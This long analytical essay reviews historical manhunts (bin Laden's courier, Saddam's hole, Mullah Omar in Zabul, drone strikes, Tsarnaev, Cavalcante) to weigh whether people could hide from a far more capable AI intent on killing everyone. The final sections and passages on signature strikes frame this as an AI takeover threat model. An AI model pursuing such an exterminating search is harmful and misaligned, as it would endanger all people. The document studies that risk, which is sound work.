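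Travis Decker, a former soldier accused of killing his three daughters, vanished in the Cascade Mountains of Washington state at the end of May. Searchers covered hundreds of square kilometres of forest with helicopters, drones and dogs, and followed up possible sightings far from where they had started. In September they found his remains on a mountainside less than 2 km from the campground where police had found the girls' bodies. He had probably been dead for much of the summer, while the authorities were searching for a living man. A corpse soon cools to the temperature of the ground, and then a heat camera cannot pick it out.

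This is a reason to be careful with cases in which a hunted person disappears. On 26 August 2025 Dezi Freeman, who rejected the Australian government's authority, shot dead two police officers at his home in Porepunkah, in the mountains of Victoria, and ran into the bush. More than 450 police joined the search, with aircraft, dogs and soldiers, and the state offered a reward of A$1 million. The searchers had not found him by the end of the year. Police said he might be living in the bush, staying with someone who was sheltering him, or dead.

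## Hiding among other people: bin Laden, Saddam Hussein and Mullah Omar

Eric Rudolph and Tom Phillips stayed hidden in the woods but encountered police when they went into town for supplies. Osama bin Laden, Saddam Hussein and, by the most detailed account, the Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, lived with people who brought them food. Aircraft and satellites could easily see the roofs over them. They also watched bin Laden himself in a garden for months, but could not identify him because men look much alike from above.

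### The courier and the house in Abbottabad

After bin Laden walked out of Tora Bora in December 2001, American intelligence had no firm idea where he was for most of the next decade. The CIA's team concentrated on his couriers. According to Arab News, the team reasoned that bin Laden would not tell even his senior commanders where he lived, but that someone he trusted had to carry any messages he sent.

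About eight hours after bin Laden's death, American officials explained by telephone how a courier had led them to him. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, prisoners knew the courier only by a nickname. They said he was close to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 11 September attacks, and might be living with bin Laden. The CIA learned his real name in about 2007. Two years later it worked out which parts of Pakistan he and his brother operated in, but the brothers were so careful that it could not find their home until August 2010.

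The officials would not explain how they had identified him, but later accounts add some of the missing steps. According to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum, an intercepted telephone call in 2010 allowed the searchers to locate him in Peshawar, in north-western Pakistan. There they found his white jeep, which had a picture of a rhinoceros on its spare tyre. He had kept telephones away from the house, so they found it by following the jeep.

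The house was in Abbottabad, a prosperous town about 55 km north of Islamabad where many retired soldiers lived. It stood on a plot about eight times the size of its neighbours', behind walls 3.7 to 5.5 m high topped with barbed wire. A 2.1 m wall screened the third-floor terrace. The occupants burned their rubbish, while the neighbours put theirs out for collection. The house had no telephone or internet connection. The CIA's *Minutes and Years* also reports that its windows were opaque and its two registered owners had no visible income to pay for it.

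Each precaution blocked one way of finding bin Laden, but together they made the house conspicuous. That helped only searchers who already had a reason to look at it. The compound had stood for five years, and the National Security Archive holds official satellite images of the site from before and after its construction. Pakistan had roughly 25 million households. If one in 10,000 was as secretive as this one, a search for secretive houses would have found about 2,500, many belonging to smugglers, feuding families or people who valued their privacy.

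The accounts conflict. The CIA's history dates the link between the courier and the house to late 2010 in one passage and to August in another. A news story reprinted in Kompas (2011) reported that intelligence officials had known about the house for years but had expected bin Laden to have heavily armed guards, and nobody patrolled the house. That is hard to reconcile with the White House briefing, in which an official said the searchers were shocked when they saw the compound. If the story is right, officials had seen the hiding place and dismissed it because it lacked the guards they expected.

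On the night of the announcement, officials also said that bin Laden had resisted and died in a firefight. A day later, MPR News' *White House* (2011) reported the administration's correction that he had been unarmed. A Senate committee concluded in 2014 that the most valuable information about the courier had not come from the CIA's harsh interrogation of prisoners, but the CIA disputed this.

In 2015 the journalist Seymour Hersh rejected the story of the courier. He wrote that Pakistan's intelligence service had been holding bin Laden prisoner and that a former Pakistani officer had sold bin Laden's location to the CIA. The White House denied this account. The Intercept (2015) then reviewed files that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence. The courier's story rarely came up in them, but a secret budget document for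 Congress listed the identification of the courier and the compound as a highlight of the previous year.

Letters from the house also count against Hersh's claim that bin Laden was a prisoner, because they show him arranging his own move. In January 2011 he wrote to the two brothers after an angry argument, thanking them for carrying a heavy burden for eight years. By February he had agreed that they could hand the job to others, and he planned to move by September. The American government released these letters, so a sceptic could doubt them too, but forging years of private correspondence would have been a huge task.

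### The man in the garden

CIA officers watched the house from another nearby while satellites and aircraft photographed it. Most days a tall man came out and walked laps around a vegetable garden inside the walls. He never left the compound, and the analysts called him the Pacer. No camera caught his face clearly. Pakistan's official inquiry later heard from the family that bin Laden wore a cowboy hat outdoors to avoid being recognised from above.

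Imagery specialists tried to work out the man's height from his shadow. On level ground the height is

h = L tan e

where L is the length of the shadow and e is the angle of the sun above the horizon. With the sun at 45°, the shadow is as long as the man is tall. If each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, misjudging the shadow's end by one pixel changes the estimate by 30 cm. The specialists reportedly put the man between 1.73 and 2.03 m. Bin Laden was about 1.93 m tall, but the range probably included one Pakistani man in five.

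Analysts got better evidence by working out who lived in the compound. Besides the brothers' two families there was a third, whose size and makeup matched the relatives analysts expected to be with bin Laden. The CIA also had a Pakistani doctor run a vaccination campaign to try to get the children's DNA, but this does not seem to have worked. Good Morning America reported that nobody had definitely seen bin Laden in the compound when President Barack Obama ordered the raid.

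The analysts disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the figures that journalists reported from the White House meetings. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but some said 40% or even 30%. Bob Woodward, quoted on the blog emptywheel (2011), attributed the 40% to Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center. Obama complained that such numbers disguised uncertainty. According to WUSF (2014), he called it a "55-45 situation" in a television interview a week after the raid.

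They all had much the same evidence, and most of it fitted other explanations. The occupant could have been another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that he is bin Laden. If a family matching bin Laden's is four times as likely to be in the house with him as with anyone else, finding one raises the odds to four to one, or 80%. Another month in which the man stays indoors or walks in the garden leaves the probability at 80%, because a drug dealer in hiding would do the same. More surveillance could therefore add little certainty.

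Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that the president needed only one number. If one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, someone who cannot tell them apart has a 60% chance of drawing red. In the same way, a decision-maker who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%. They wanted analysts to state separately how much that figure might shift with more information. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes their claim that Obama settled on fifty-fifty, and reads his complaint as meaning that he had to decide without knowing. That reading fits his words better. But Friedman and Zeckhauser's question about how much the estimate might shift was more useful to the searchers, because delay might bring no new evidence and give the man time to move.

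According to the CIA, US commandos landed at half past midnight on 2 May 2011 and killed bin Laden within nine minutes. Pentagon officials told Good Morning America that one of his wives had identified him by name. DNA tests confirmed his identity. Neither the Pentagon officials nor the CIA had known that he planned to leave in September.

### Saddam Hussein, December 2003

Almost every Iraqi knew Saddam Hussein's face, yet he hid in Iraq for eight months after American troops took Baghdad in April 2003. The United States offered $25 million for information. It printed the names of the 55 most wanted members of his government on playing cards and had captured or killed most of them by December, but the captured ministers and generals did not know where he was.

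Army officers in Tikrit, Saddam's home region, came to believe that he was relying on people without official rank. A few local families, many of them linked by marriage, had long supplied his bodyguards, drivers and cooks. The officers used prisoners' statements, seized papers and family photographs to chart who was related to whom and who had done which job. The chart eventually held about 300 names.

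Eric Maddox, an Army interrogator attached to a special operations team there, questioned hundreds of prisoners over the following months. He became convinced that a former bodyguard from one of these families, Muhammad Ibrahim al-Muslit, was in contact with Saddam. Soldiers detained Muslit's relatives and associates, and each arrest narrowed the search. They caught him in Baghdad on 12 December. The next day, after Maddox questioned him, Muslit told them about a farm near ad-Dawr, a town on the Tigris south of Tikrit.

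That evening about 600 soldiers surrounded two sites near the town and found nothing. They then searched a small walled yard nearby that contained a mud hut. A rug and some dirt covered a foam lid, which hid a hole about 2 m deep with an air pipe and room for one man to lie down. Saddam was inside with a pistol, which he did not use. In some accounts a soldier found the hole by noticing the edge of the lid, and in others Muslit pointed to the spot.

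Soldiers standing in the yard almost missed the hole, and an aerial camera had even less chance of finding it. But Saddam needed the hole only when troops came close. The rest of the time he relied on the hut looking like any other farm building along the river. He later told an FBI interviewer that he had sheltered at the same farm in 1959, after joining a failed attempt to kill Iraq's prime minister. The chart of families was useful because he had returned to people he had known for decades.

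### Mullah Omar in Zabul

Mullah Omar had an advantage over Saddam because few people knew what he looked like. Only a handful of photographs of him are thought to exist. He led the Taliban government until December 2001, when he handed power to his defence minister and left Kandahar. The United States put a $10 million bounty on him, and its officials said for years that he was in Pakistan.

The Dutch journalist Bette Dam spent five years investigating what had happened to Mullah Omar. In December 2018 she interviewed Abdul Jabbar Omari, who guarded him from his disappearance until his death. Her report, *The Secret Life of Mullah Omar*, concluded that he never went to Pakistan after 2001. Two cars took him and a few companions to Qalat, the capital of Zabul, a poor, mountainous province of southern Afghanistan. He lived there with a taxi driver's family, in a room whose entrance looked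 like a cupboard high on the wall. The driver told his wife only that the guest was a senior Taliban figure and that talking about him would get them all killed.

American or allied troops came close twice, according to Omari. Once, the two men hid behind a pile of firewood as soldiers walked past. Another time, soldiers searched every room of the house except the hidden one. Omari did not know whether they were looking for Mullah Omar or were on a routine patrol.

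When the Americans began building a base a few minutes' walk away in 2004, the two men decided to move. Dam also writes that they spent four years in the house, so the move may have come a year later. They went to a shack behind a farmhouse about 30 km to the south-east, in his father's home district. The Americans then built another base, for about a thousand soldiers, some 5 km away. Mullah Omar often hid in irrigation tunnels beside the shack when he heard troops. He stayed at the shack until he fell ill and died on 23 April 2013.

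Mullah Omar had an old Nokia phone without a SIM card, which he used only to record himself reciting the Quran. A messenger came every three to seven months with questions that the Taliban leaders in Pakistan could not settle. He could serve as a figurehead with so little contact, but he could not have run a war.

Afghan intelligence officers in Zabul noticed that Omari was rarely at home but was not with the Taliban either, and then heard that his wife had given birth. They suspected he was nearby with Mullah Omar, and questioned his neighbours without success. A tribal leader told Dam that provincial officials passed their suspicion to President Hamid Karzai, and that the Americans would not believe him. Karzai's spokesman said the president knew nothing about it.

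American reports from elsewhere were misleading. According to a military log from August 2006, Mullah Omar met bin Laden every month, with about twenty people present, in Quetta or villages along the border. But bin Laden was by then living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, where the brothers kept even their neighbours away, so the log was almost certainly wrong whichever country Mullah Omar was in.

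Afghan officials dismissed Dam's account. DW's *Taliban founder lived near US military base* reported that President Ashraf Ghani's spokesman called it a "delusional claim" and said the government had evidence that Mullah Omar lived and died in Pakistan. David Petraeus, who had commanded the forces in Afghanistan and later ran the CIA, also doubted it. According to Stars and Stripes, he thought a wanted man was unlikely to stay in a country with more than 140,000 American and NATO troops. Rahmatullah Nabil, a former head of Afghan intelligence, told TOLOnews that Pakistan's military had kept Mullah Omar under watch and that he died in Karachi. *From Mullah Omar to Mansur* reports that before Dam published, many people believed he had lived in Quetta until 2008 and then gone to Karachi.

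Petraeus's argument is the weakest of these. Spread evenly, 140,000 troops would have been one to every 4.7 km², and most were on bases. Soldiers who met an unknown bearded villager would have had no useful photograph of Omar to compare him with. Dam's main witness, Omari, is a bigger problem for her account. He was in Afghan custody when she met him, and he had reason to protect his hosts and honour his leader. The Taliban backed the story, but it suited them to deny that their founder had depended on Pakistan.

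A senior Afghan intelligence official privately confirmed Dam's account that Mullah Omar had lived with Omari in Zabul, contradicting his own government. In November 2022, the Taliban showed his tomb in Zabul, according to VOA's *Taliban Reveal Burial Place of Founder Mullah Omar, Nine Years After Death* (2022). Afghan Witness' *Using OSINT to uncover the location of Mullah Omar's grave* (2022) matched the Taliban's pictures to a place in the district where Dam said he died. His family could have brought his body from Karachi, so the grave does not settle where he lived. On balance, Dam's account is more likely than its rivals, because she interviewed identifiable people who had been close to him and his hosts, and the governments that disagreed never published their evidence.

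### Living under armed drones in Pakistan

Most of bin Laden's men had to keep an organisation running. After the fall of the Taliban, some al-Qaeda members hid in Karachi, Rawalpindi and other Pakistani cities. Police arrested enough of them that the rest moved to the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the government had little control. The first US drone strike there, in June 2004, killed the militant leader Nek Mohammed, reportedly after the United States located his satellite phone. By one count, the United States carried out about ten strikes in the first four years and about 120 in 2010 alone.

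*Were Drone Strikes Effective? (2022)* traces the effects of the strikes through more than 400 Arabic documents from bin Laden's house, including about 250 letters to, from or between al-Qaeda's leaders. The letters are franker than public statements, but they cover only the top of the organisation and stop in May 2011. They show that the leaders were slow to change. One of them, Sheikh Saeed, told bin Laden in 2006 that taking every precaution would mean getting less done. In 2008 the leaders were still meeting Taliban delegations and a television journalist.

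They tightened their security only in 2010. That April bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ordered a halt to meetings. In the summer Attiya Abd al-Rahman, who ran daily operations, proposed stopping most activity in the tribal areas. He avoided main roads and let cars near his hiding place only in exceptional cases, and only if they looked local. Some members could not travel by car at all. In October bin Laden told Zawahiri to deal with everyone through one or two couriers, who should visit rarely, even if work suffered.

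According to a former American drone operator, some Taliban leaders put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and took out different ones, so a searcher who tracked a card to a house could be tracking the wrong man.

These precautions made al-Qaeda slow. In early 2011, after a strike narrowly missed him, Attiya wrote that "any message and any movement is danger" and that his next letter might take three months. The restrictions held up the transfer of $1 million and the release of a recorded speech by bin Laden. The leaders could not meet to discuss Attiya's promotion. Al-Qaeda's North African branch asked in March 2010 whether to accept a truce with Mauritania, and bin Laden had still not decided in October.

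The strikes also killed specialists faster than al-Qaeda could train new ones. It could not find a suitable person to lead attacks abroad, and Attiya took on the job himself. Three men helping to move bin Laden's son Hamza died one after another. Members with foreign branches and ambitions of their own ignored instructions, although that had also happened before 2010. Al-Qaeda was short of money as well. Even so, in 2010 the leaders negotiated the ransom of an Afghan diplomat, sent men to attack the American base at Bagram and prepared a plot against oil tankers.

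Regan found that killing al-Qaeda's leaders neither caused the group to decline nor reduced its attacks worldwide, and that strikes cut local attacks for at most four weeks. The two findings are compatible, because a headquarters can become slow and poorly staffed while branches in other countries carry on without it.

In January 2011 bin Laden authorised everyone to leave the tribal areas. Moving back to the cities would protect them from drones, which did not strike there, but expose them again to police and informers. Some men refused to go because they would rather die than be arrested. Less than a week before his death, bin Laden wrote to Attiya that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security error.

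### Looking for one man and looking for anyone

From about 2008 the United States also carried out signature strikes, in which drones attacked groups that behaved like militants but whose names the Americans did not know. The Intercept reported from leaked documents that the American military in Afghanistan counted unidentified people killed in strikes as enemies even if they were not the intended targets.

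In January 2015 a drone attacked an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border after hundreds of hours of surveillance, according to the White House. The crew believed that only militants were inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom their captors had kept out of sight. Surveillance had shown that the compound was in use, and the attackers could kill its occupants without identifying them.

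Obama's advisers had considered bombing the Abbottabad house in the same way. Bombs would have killed the Pacer, whoever he was, along with the women and children in the house and perhaps neighbours. According to the CIA, Obama chose commandos partly because they could confirm who the man was. The long investigation was necessary because the United States wanted one particular man and hoped to avoid killing others.

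The difference affects the number of false alarms. Pakistan had about 180 million people in 2011. A system that could see every face, always recognised bin Laden and mistook only one other person in 100,000 for him would still have flagged 1,800 wrong people. For an attacker who wanted to kill everyone in Pakistan, any person would be a correct detection, and only things like cattle, warm engines and empty houses would be false alarms.

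Such an attacker can skip identification. If the hider looks like his neighbours, the identification step in section 1's five-step search might work only 5% of the time instead of 80%. The whole search would then succeed about 2% of the time, compared with about 41% if the attacker skipped that step. Section 8 considers what this means for people hiding from an AI that wants to kill everyone.

An attacker who wants to reach everybody has a much larger job, though. Bin Laden's pursuers could stop after finding one man, while this attacker would also have to reach people in tunnels and caves that sensors cannot see into. Hiding among other people would no longer help, and even a good hiding place inside a house would protect people less than it protected Mullah Omar. His room behind the cupboard worked because soldiers searched the house and left. An attacker willing to destroy the house would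 not have had to find the room.

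## How hunted people were found

Searchers eventually found 14 of the 16 people in the table below. Nine of the cases come from earlier sections. The other seven are three long hunts for wanted leaders and four hunts in which aircraft did unusually well.

| Hunted person | Time hidden | Main overhead effort | What first gave the location | What overhead search added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
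| Osama bin Laden | 9 years from Tora Bora | Satellites, aircraft and drones | Prisoners described his courier, and an intercepted call led to the courier | Months of watching the house, without identifying him |
| Saddam Hussein | 8 months | Aircraft and drones over Iraq | A prisoner | Nothing reported |
| Mullah Omar | 11 years, until he died | Aircraft and drones over Afghanistan | Nobody found him | – |
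| Yahya Sinwar | 1 year | Drones over Gaza day and night | A patrol ran into him | A small drone filmed him in the house |
| Eric Rudolph | 5 years | Helicopters with infrared cameras | A policeman ran into him | Nothing |
| Joseph Kony | From 2008; still free in November 2025 | Aircraft with infrared and video cameras | Nobody had found him | Leaflets and loudspeakers drew his followers away |
| Tom Phillips | Almost 4 years | Helicopters and drones | A member of the public reported a burglary | Nothing |
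| Grant Hardin | 12 days | Helicopters and drones | Dogs picked up his scent | Nothing reported |
| Goh Peng Tuan | Several years | Flights over the Malayan jungle | Police intelligence | Bombers killed him |
| Radovan Karadzic | About 11 years | NATO aircraft over Bosnia, while he lived in Serbia | A traced telephone number, by press accounts | Nothing |
| Ratko Mladic | About 9 years after the army stopped sheltering him | NATO aircraft over Bosnia, while he lived in Serbia | Police searched his relatives' houses | Nothing |
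| Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | 5 years | Aircraft and drones over Iraq and Syria | An informant and prisoners | A watch on the house before the raid |
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi | About 3 years | Drones over Iraq | A prisoner named his adviser, and drones followed the adviser to him | Jets bombed the house |
| Dzhokhar Tsarnaev | 18 hours | Helicopters with infrared cameras | The owner of the boat he was in | A thermal camera confirmed he was there |
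| Danelo Cavalcante | 13 days | Helicopters, drones and aeroplanes | An aeroplane's thermal camera, after sightings and a burglar alarm | The crew guided the team that surrounded him |
| Teruo Nakamura | About 30 years | Routine military flights | Pilots or an islander; accounts differ | Aircraft fixed the position of his clearing |

Karadzic, the Bosnian Serbs' political leader in the war of the 1990s, lived in Belgrade under a false name. He grew a long white beard, practised alternative medicine and lectured in public. Serbian agents arrested him on a city bus in July 2008, two weeks after a new government took office. Journalists later reported that the agents had traced him through a telephone number his brother used. Police arrested Mladic, the Bosnian Serbs' military commander, at a cousin's house in May 2011, when Serbia was trying to join the European Union. In both cases the government's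 willingness to look probably mattered more than any sensor.

Al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, avoided telephones and relied on couriers. Iraqi officials credited a captured aide with helping to find him, while Kurdish-led forces in Syria credited an informant close to him, who they said had stolen his underwear for a DNA test. Aircraft watched the house where he was hiding in north-western Syria until American commandos raided it in October 2019. He blew himself up in a tunnel underneath.

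In nine of the 14 successful hunts (64%), searchers got the location from an informer, a prisoner or a witness, or came upon the person on the ground, with no sign that an aircraft or an intercepted message led them there. Telephone calls helped to locate bin Laden and Karadzic. Aircraft located Zarqawi and Cavalcante, and perhaps Nakamura. If an islander found Nakamura, the share rises to ten in 14 (71%). The 14 hunts are not a random sample, and even if they were, the true share for all successful hunts could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 87%.

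### Following Zarqawi's adviser, 2006

Zarqawi, the Jordanian leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, organised many of its bombings after the American invasion. According to Defense Media Network, the breakthrough in the search for him came on 18 May 2006, in a report of a prisoner's interrogation. The prisoner had given the Baghdad address of Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, Abd al-Rahman, and said that Rahman visited Zarqawi every seven to ten days. The journalist Mark Bowden later reported that Rahman changed cars on the way and that a small blue car would take him to Zarqawi.

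Drones then watched Rahman's home around the clock and followed him whenever he went out. Overhead search was especially useful here because the crews had only one house to watch in a city of about six million people and knew which journey to wait for. They could also follow him for hours without the risk that he would notice a car behind him. As weeks passed, pressure grew on commanders to arrest him instead, which would have warned Zarqawi.

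On 7 June Rahman led the drones to a house at Hibhib, north-east of Baghdad. On the prisoner's schedule, he would have made two or three visits since 18 May, so either he went less often or the crews lost him at least once. According to Garamone's *Zarqawi air strike shows aerial flexibility, general says*, two F-16s were already in the air on a routine mission. One of them dropped two bombs, which killed both men.

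Several groups claimed credit for finding Zarqawi. The American military's spokesman, William Caldwell, told reporters that someone inside Zarqawi's network had pointed to Rahman, and that the first clear evidence came about a month and a half before the strike (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2006). That is several weeks earlier than the interrogation report, though Rahman's name may have come first and his address later. Iraq's prime minister credited tips from local people to Iraqi soldiers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A long trail to finding Zarqawi*. The Los Angeles Times' *‘We Knew Him’* reported that Jordan's intelligence service had set up offices in Iraq and worked with a large Sunni tribe to collect information. The Americans had also monitored Rahman's mobile phone, according to The Washington Times (2006). These accounts could all be partly true, and in all of them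 the drones started from a name that people had supplied.

### The man in the boat, 2013

Four days after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, the police used the tracking system of a car the bombers had stolen to trace them, two brothers, to the suburb of Watertown. One died after a gunfight. The other, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, drove off at 12.49 am on 19 April, abandoned the car about 800 m away and ran.

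More than 2,500 officers from 116 agencies gathered in Watertown that day, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings*. They searched houses along 20 streets while the authorities asked nearly a million people in and around Boston to stay indoors. Watertown's police, who normally took about 30 emergency calls a day, took more than 500. Police stopped a train in Connecticut to look for a taxi passenger, partly because a misspelt name made his taxi driver appear to be on a terrorist watch list.

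By 4.30 pm most of the house searches were over, and the commanders thought Tsarnaev might have left the area. They lifted the request to stay indoors at 6.03. A resident went out, saw blood on the cover of the boat in his yard and looked underneath. At 6.42 he called to report a bleeding man hiding inside (KVPR, 2013). A state police helicopter then detected Tsarnaev with an infrared camera, and officers could follow his movements from a safe distance. He gave himself up at 8.41.

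The camera could evidently detect Tsarnaev through the boat's plastic cover, yet the aerial search had missed him all day. The boat reportedly stood just outside the area that officers had searched house by house. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bloody trail, surprised boat owner helped find Tsarnaev* quotes Boston's police commissioner, Ed Davis, as saying, "We thought we got the perimeter solid." A helicopter crew had thousands of warm objects below them, and in daylight the sun had probably heated the cover enough to mask a body. The owner's report directed them to one boat in the cool of the evening. The request that residents stay indoors may have delayed the discovery by keeping the owner out of his yard.

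### The aeroplane over Chester County, 2023

Danelo Cavalcante escaped from a Pennsylvania prison on 31 August 2023, nine days after a judge sentenced him to life for murdering a former girlfriend. Hundreds of officers searched for him on foot and from the air. He slipped out of one cordon, stole a van and on 9 September tried to contact two former co-workers, who both reported him, according to CrimeOnline's *DEA Releases Thermal Camera Footage of Fugitive Danelo Cavalcante* (2023). Two days later somebody saw him crouching by a line of trees, and that night he stole a rifle from a garage while the owner shot at him.

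The police drew a new cordon around nearly 26 km². On the evening of 12 September they asked the US Drug Enforcement Administration for a plane with a thermal camera, Corrections1 reported. Shortly after midnight a burglar alarm went off in a house. Officers found nobody there, but the plane came to scan the area. At about 1 am its crew detected a heat source moving through thick brush, according to the Pennsylvania State Police's *State Police Announce Capture of Escaped Chester County Inmate*. A thunderstorm drove the plane away, so officers surrounded the spot and waited. They moved in at about 8 am, and a police dog caught Cavalcante as he tried to crawl off.

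Cavalcante's case is the clearest in the table of a sensor finding somebody whom no one on the ground could see. The cordon had made the search much easier. With the figures from section 1's example, a plane that sweeps 20 km² an hour has a 54% chance of finding a person within an hour in an area of 26 km², but only a 2% chance in 1,000 km². The alarm narrowed the area further. Cavalcante was also moving, which helped the crew tell him from a warm rock.

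### Nakamura's garden, 1974

Nobody had been looking for Teruo Nakamura, a soldier from Taiwan (then a Japanese colony) who was on the Indonesian island of Morotai when American troops landed there in September 1944. He lived on and off with other survivors and later settled alone in the southern mountains. Nine of his former companions left the jungle in 1956 and thought he was probably dead.

According to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016), Nakamura cooked only in the dark to hide his smoke, and he did not hunt with his rifle for fear that someone would hear it. But he needed food, so he cut a clearing in the rainforest and grew bananas, taro and other crops. Aircraft from a nearby base passed overhead for years, and he took them as proof that the war was still going on.

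Over the years, Indonesian pilots noted signs of people in oddly remote places, according to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* (2015), a historian's account of Nakamura's case. The information stayed at the base until 1974, when another Japanese soldier, Hiroo Onoda, surrendered in the Philippines and the news reminded people of the sightings. A Japanese mission collecting the bones of the war dead heard about them, and Japan asked Indonesia for help. Pilots then found the clearing without much difficulty. Soldiers took three days to reach it on foot and met Nakamura on 18 December.

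TIME's *The Last Last Soldier?*, a news report from the following weeks, instead reports that an islander spotted Nakamura and alerted the authorities. Taipei Times likewise attributes the expedition to local reports of a "naked wild man". TIME's report is closer to the event, but Mike Dash could draw on later research. Both versions may be partly right, since some islanders knew about Nakamura, and villagers said a local hunter used to bring him salt and sugar.

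If the pilots did see Nakamura's garden, his is the only case in the table in which overhead search detected a hider without a cue. Nobody then identified who had made the clearing or went to look, so his 30 years in hiding are little evidence of how he would have fared against a determined search.

Japanese officials sent costly expeditions to find Onoda on Lubang, an island about 30 km long and 10 km wide, and aircraft dropped messages from his family, according to World War 2 Database. Leaflets, loudspeakers and patrols also failed. In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old college dropout, camped there alone, and Onoda came out to confront him once he was sure that nobody else was near. Onoda later wrote that he might have shot Suzuki if Suzuki had not been wearing thick socks with sandals, which no islander would have done.

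### What studies of manhunts conclude

In *Wanted Dead or Alive*, Runkle (2011) examines why some manhunts succeed. He reviews nearly a dozen cases since 1885 in which the United States sent troops to kill or capture one person, from the Apache leader Geronimo to bin Laden.

On Tora Bora he disagreed with most earlier writers. According to the Hudson Institute's review of *Wanted Dead or Alive*, he concluded that the number of American troops did not decide the outcome. The Americans had to rely on local Pashtun forces, while bin Laden had won the loyalty of local people through years of payments. In his view, no available combination of troops and technology could have overcome both the people and the mountains. Kirkus Reviews wrote that he gave the Bush administration the benefit of the doubt, and he had worked for its National Security Council. The escapes from the surrounded Shahikot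 Valley three months later support his conclusion, but Pakistani troops' capture of thirty or so men on the border suggests that more soldiers on the exits would have caught some of those who got away.

In Runkle's cases, hunts with aircraft succeeded no more often than hunts without them. American forces had no aircraft in the two earliest hunts, for Geronimo and the Filipino leader Emilio Aguinaldo, and both succeeded. With aircraft, they succeeded in four of seven. They got Manuel Noriega in Panama, Saddam Hussein, Zarqawi and bin Laden, but failed to catch Pancho Villa in Mexico, Augusto Sandino in Nicaragua and Mohammed Farah Aideed in Somalia. Nine hunts across 125 years can't show much, though, and an aeroplane of 1916 had little in common with a modern drone. The cases also leave out the easier hunts that police could handle.

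The other main study is *Manhunting* (Marks, Meer and Nilson, 2005), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School by three officers with experience of such hunts. They interviewed police, bounty hunters, private investigators and intelligence analysts, and compared historical cases, but acknowledged that a lack of clear statistics hindered research in this area. They argued that technical systems detect observable signatures, which a fugitive can fake or suppress, but seldom reveal who trusts whom. Those ties may go back decades and leave no recent trace. In their view, investigators find well-hidden people by working through these relationships, as the Army did with Saddam's bodyguards.

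Marks and colleagues' best example of over-reliance on sensors is a 2003 hunt in the southern Philippines. A Philippine brigade, helped by American technical intelligence, spent five months looking for Khadaffy Janjalani, leader of the Islamist group Abu Sayyaf, in an area of only 10 by 6 km, and never caught him. Its officers blamed slow intelligence, but Marks and colleagues thought the officers had failed to understand how he evaded them. Nilson was the brigade's American liaison officer, so he knew the case closely but was not a neutral observer.

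The thesis is less clear about troop numbers. In 1916 General John Pershing led 4,800 men into Mexico after Villa, and about 12,000 more followed, but they never caught him. One of their best results came when Lieutenant George Patton, out buying supplies with ten men, stopped at a ranch and found one of Villa's generals. Marks and colleagues argued that big units are easy to see and give the fugitive time to leave. In occupied Iraq, however, American and allied forces caught or killed 44 of the 55 most wanted officials. But in the former Yugoslavia, American forces directly arrested only 5 of 84 war-crimes suspects in six years, while 22 gave themselves up.

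The United States had much the same satellites and aircraft for the hunt in Iraq as for the hunt for the Yugoslav suspects. Marks and colleagues explained the different outcomes mainly by control of territory. In Iraq the army could close the roads out, search any house and question anybody, but some of the Yugoslav suspects lived in Serbia, where it could do none of this. Large numbers of soldiers seem to help much more when they hold the ground and talk to people than when they chase somebody across it.

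### Why the count may mislead

People remember the long hunts, so they can underestimate aerial search. Suppose 100 fugitives go into hiding. Aircraft find 60 within a week, informers and chance encounters lead to another 30 over the next 10 years, and the last 10 are never found. Aircraft made two-thirds of the finds, but a writer who collects only hunts that lasted more than a year would miss all of those and might conclude that sensors never work.

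A similar problem affects the table, because hardly anyone writes about it when a police helicopter finds a burglar in a hedge after ten minutes. Only three of the table's hunts lasted less than a month, and aircraft located one of those fugitives and confirmed the position of another. Similarly, searchers and local people found more than 120 Japanese stragglers between 1947 and 1974, according to Mike Dash History, but the last three are the famous ones.

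The selection is also biased in the opposite direction, since four hunts are in the table because aircraft did well in them. In the other hunts, searchers found ten people. Aircraft located none of them, and eight were found with no known help from aircraft or intercepted calls.

Secrecy makes the official accounts unreliable too. Intelligence agencies have good reason to credit an informer when they actually found someone by intercepting a telephone call, because the next fugitive will then keep using his telephone. Talk of a traitor may also turn the survivors against each other. In other cases, the false account can credit aircraft. In the Second World War, British commanders who had located enemy convoys from decoded messages sent a reconnaissance plane over them before attacking, so that the crews would think the plane had found them. Agencies protect their informers in the same way,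 by making a find appear to come from another source. Because official accounts can be wrong in either direction, outsiders cannot correct the count simply by adding a few finds to the sensors' total.

The distinction between fugitives found by people and those found by sensors is also partly artificial, because surveillance changes what a fugitive can do. Fear of interception made bin Laden depend on a courier, whom prisoners could describe, and al-Baghdadi faced the same problem. Without the threat of interception, both men could have telephoned their subordinates, and fewer people would have needed to know where they lived. Karadzic, who had little to fear from aircraft in Belgrade, could lecture in public, while bin Laden never left his compound.

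Some captures on the ground did not depend on surveillance in this way. Eric Rudolph was caught looking for food behind the supermarket, long after the government had cut back the search.

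## Which limits of past searches a far more capable AI would share

The second premise of the argument from the fugitives is that what defeated past searches would also defeat a far more capable AI. This may be true for some escapes but not others, because the searches failed for different reasons. Kony's pursuers had too few aircraft for an area the size of California and could not enter the Sudanese-held territory where he often stayed. The crews over Cu Chi spent years flying over a small district, but the people they were looking for were under hardened clay.

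### Shortages, borders and barriers

| Cause of failure | Where it mattered | Would greater capability remove it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
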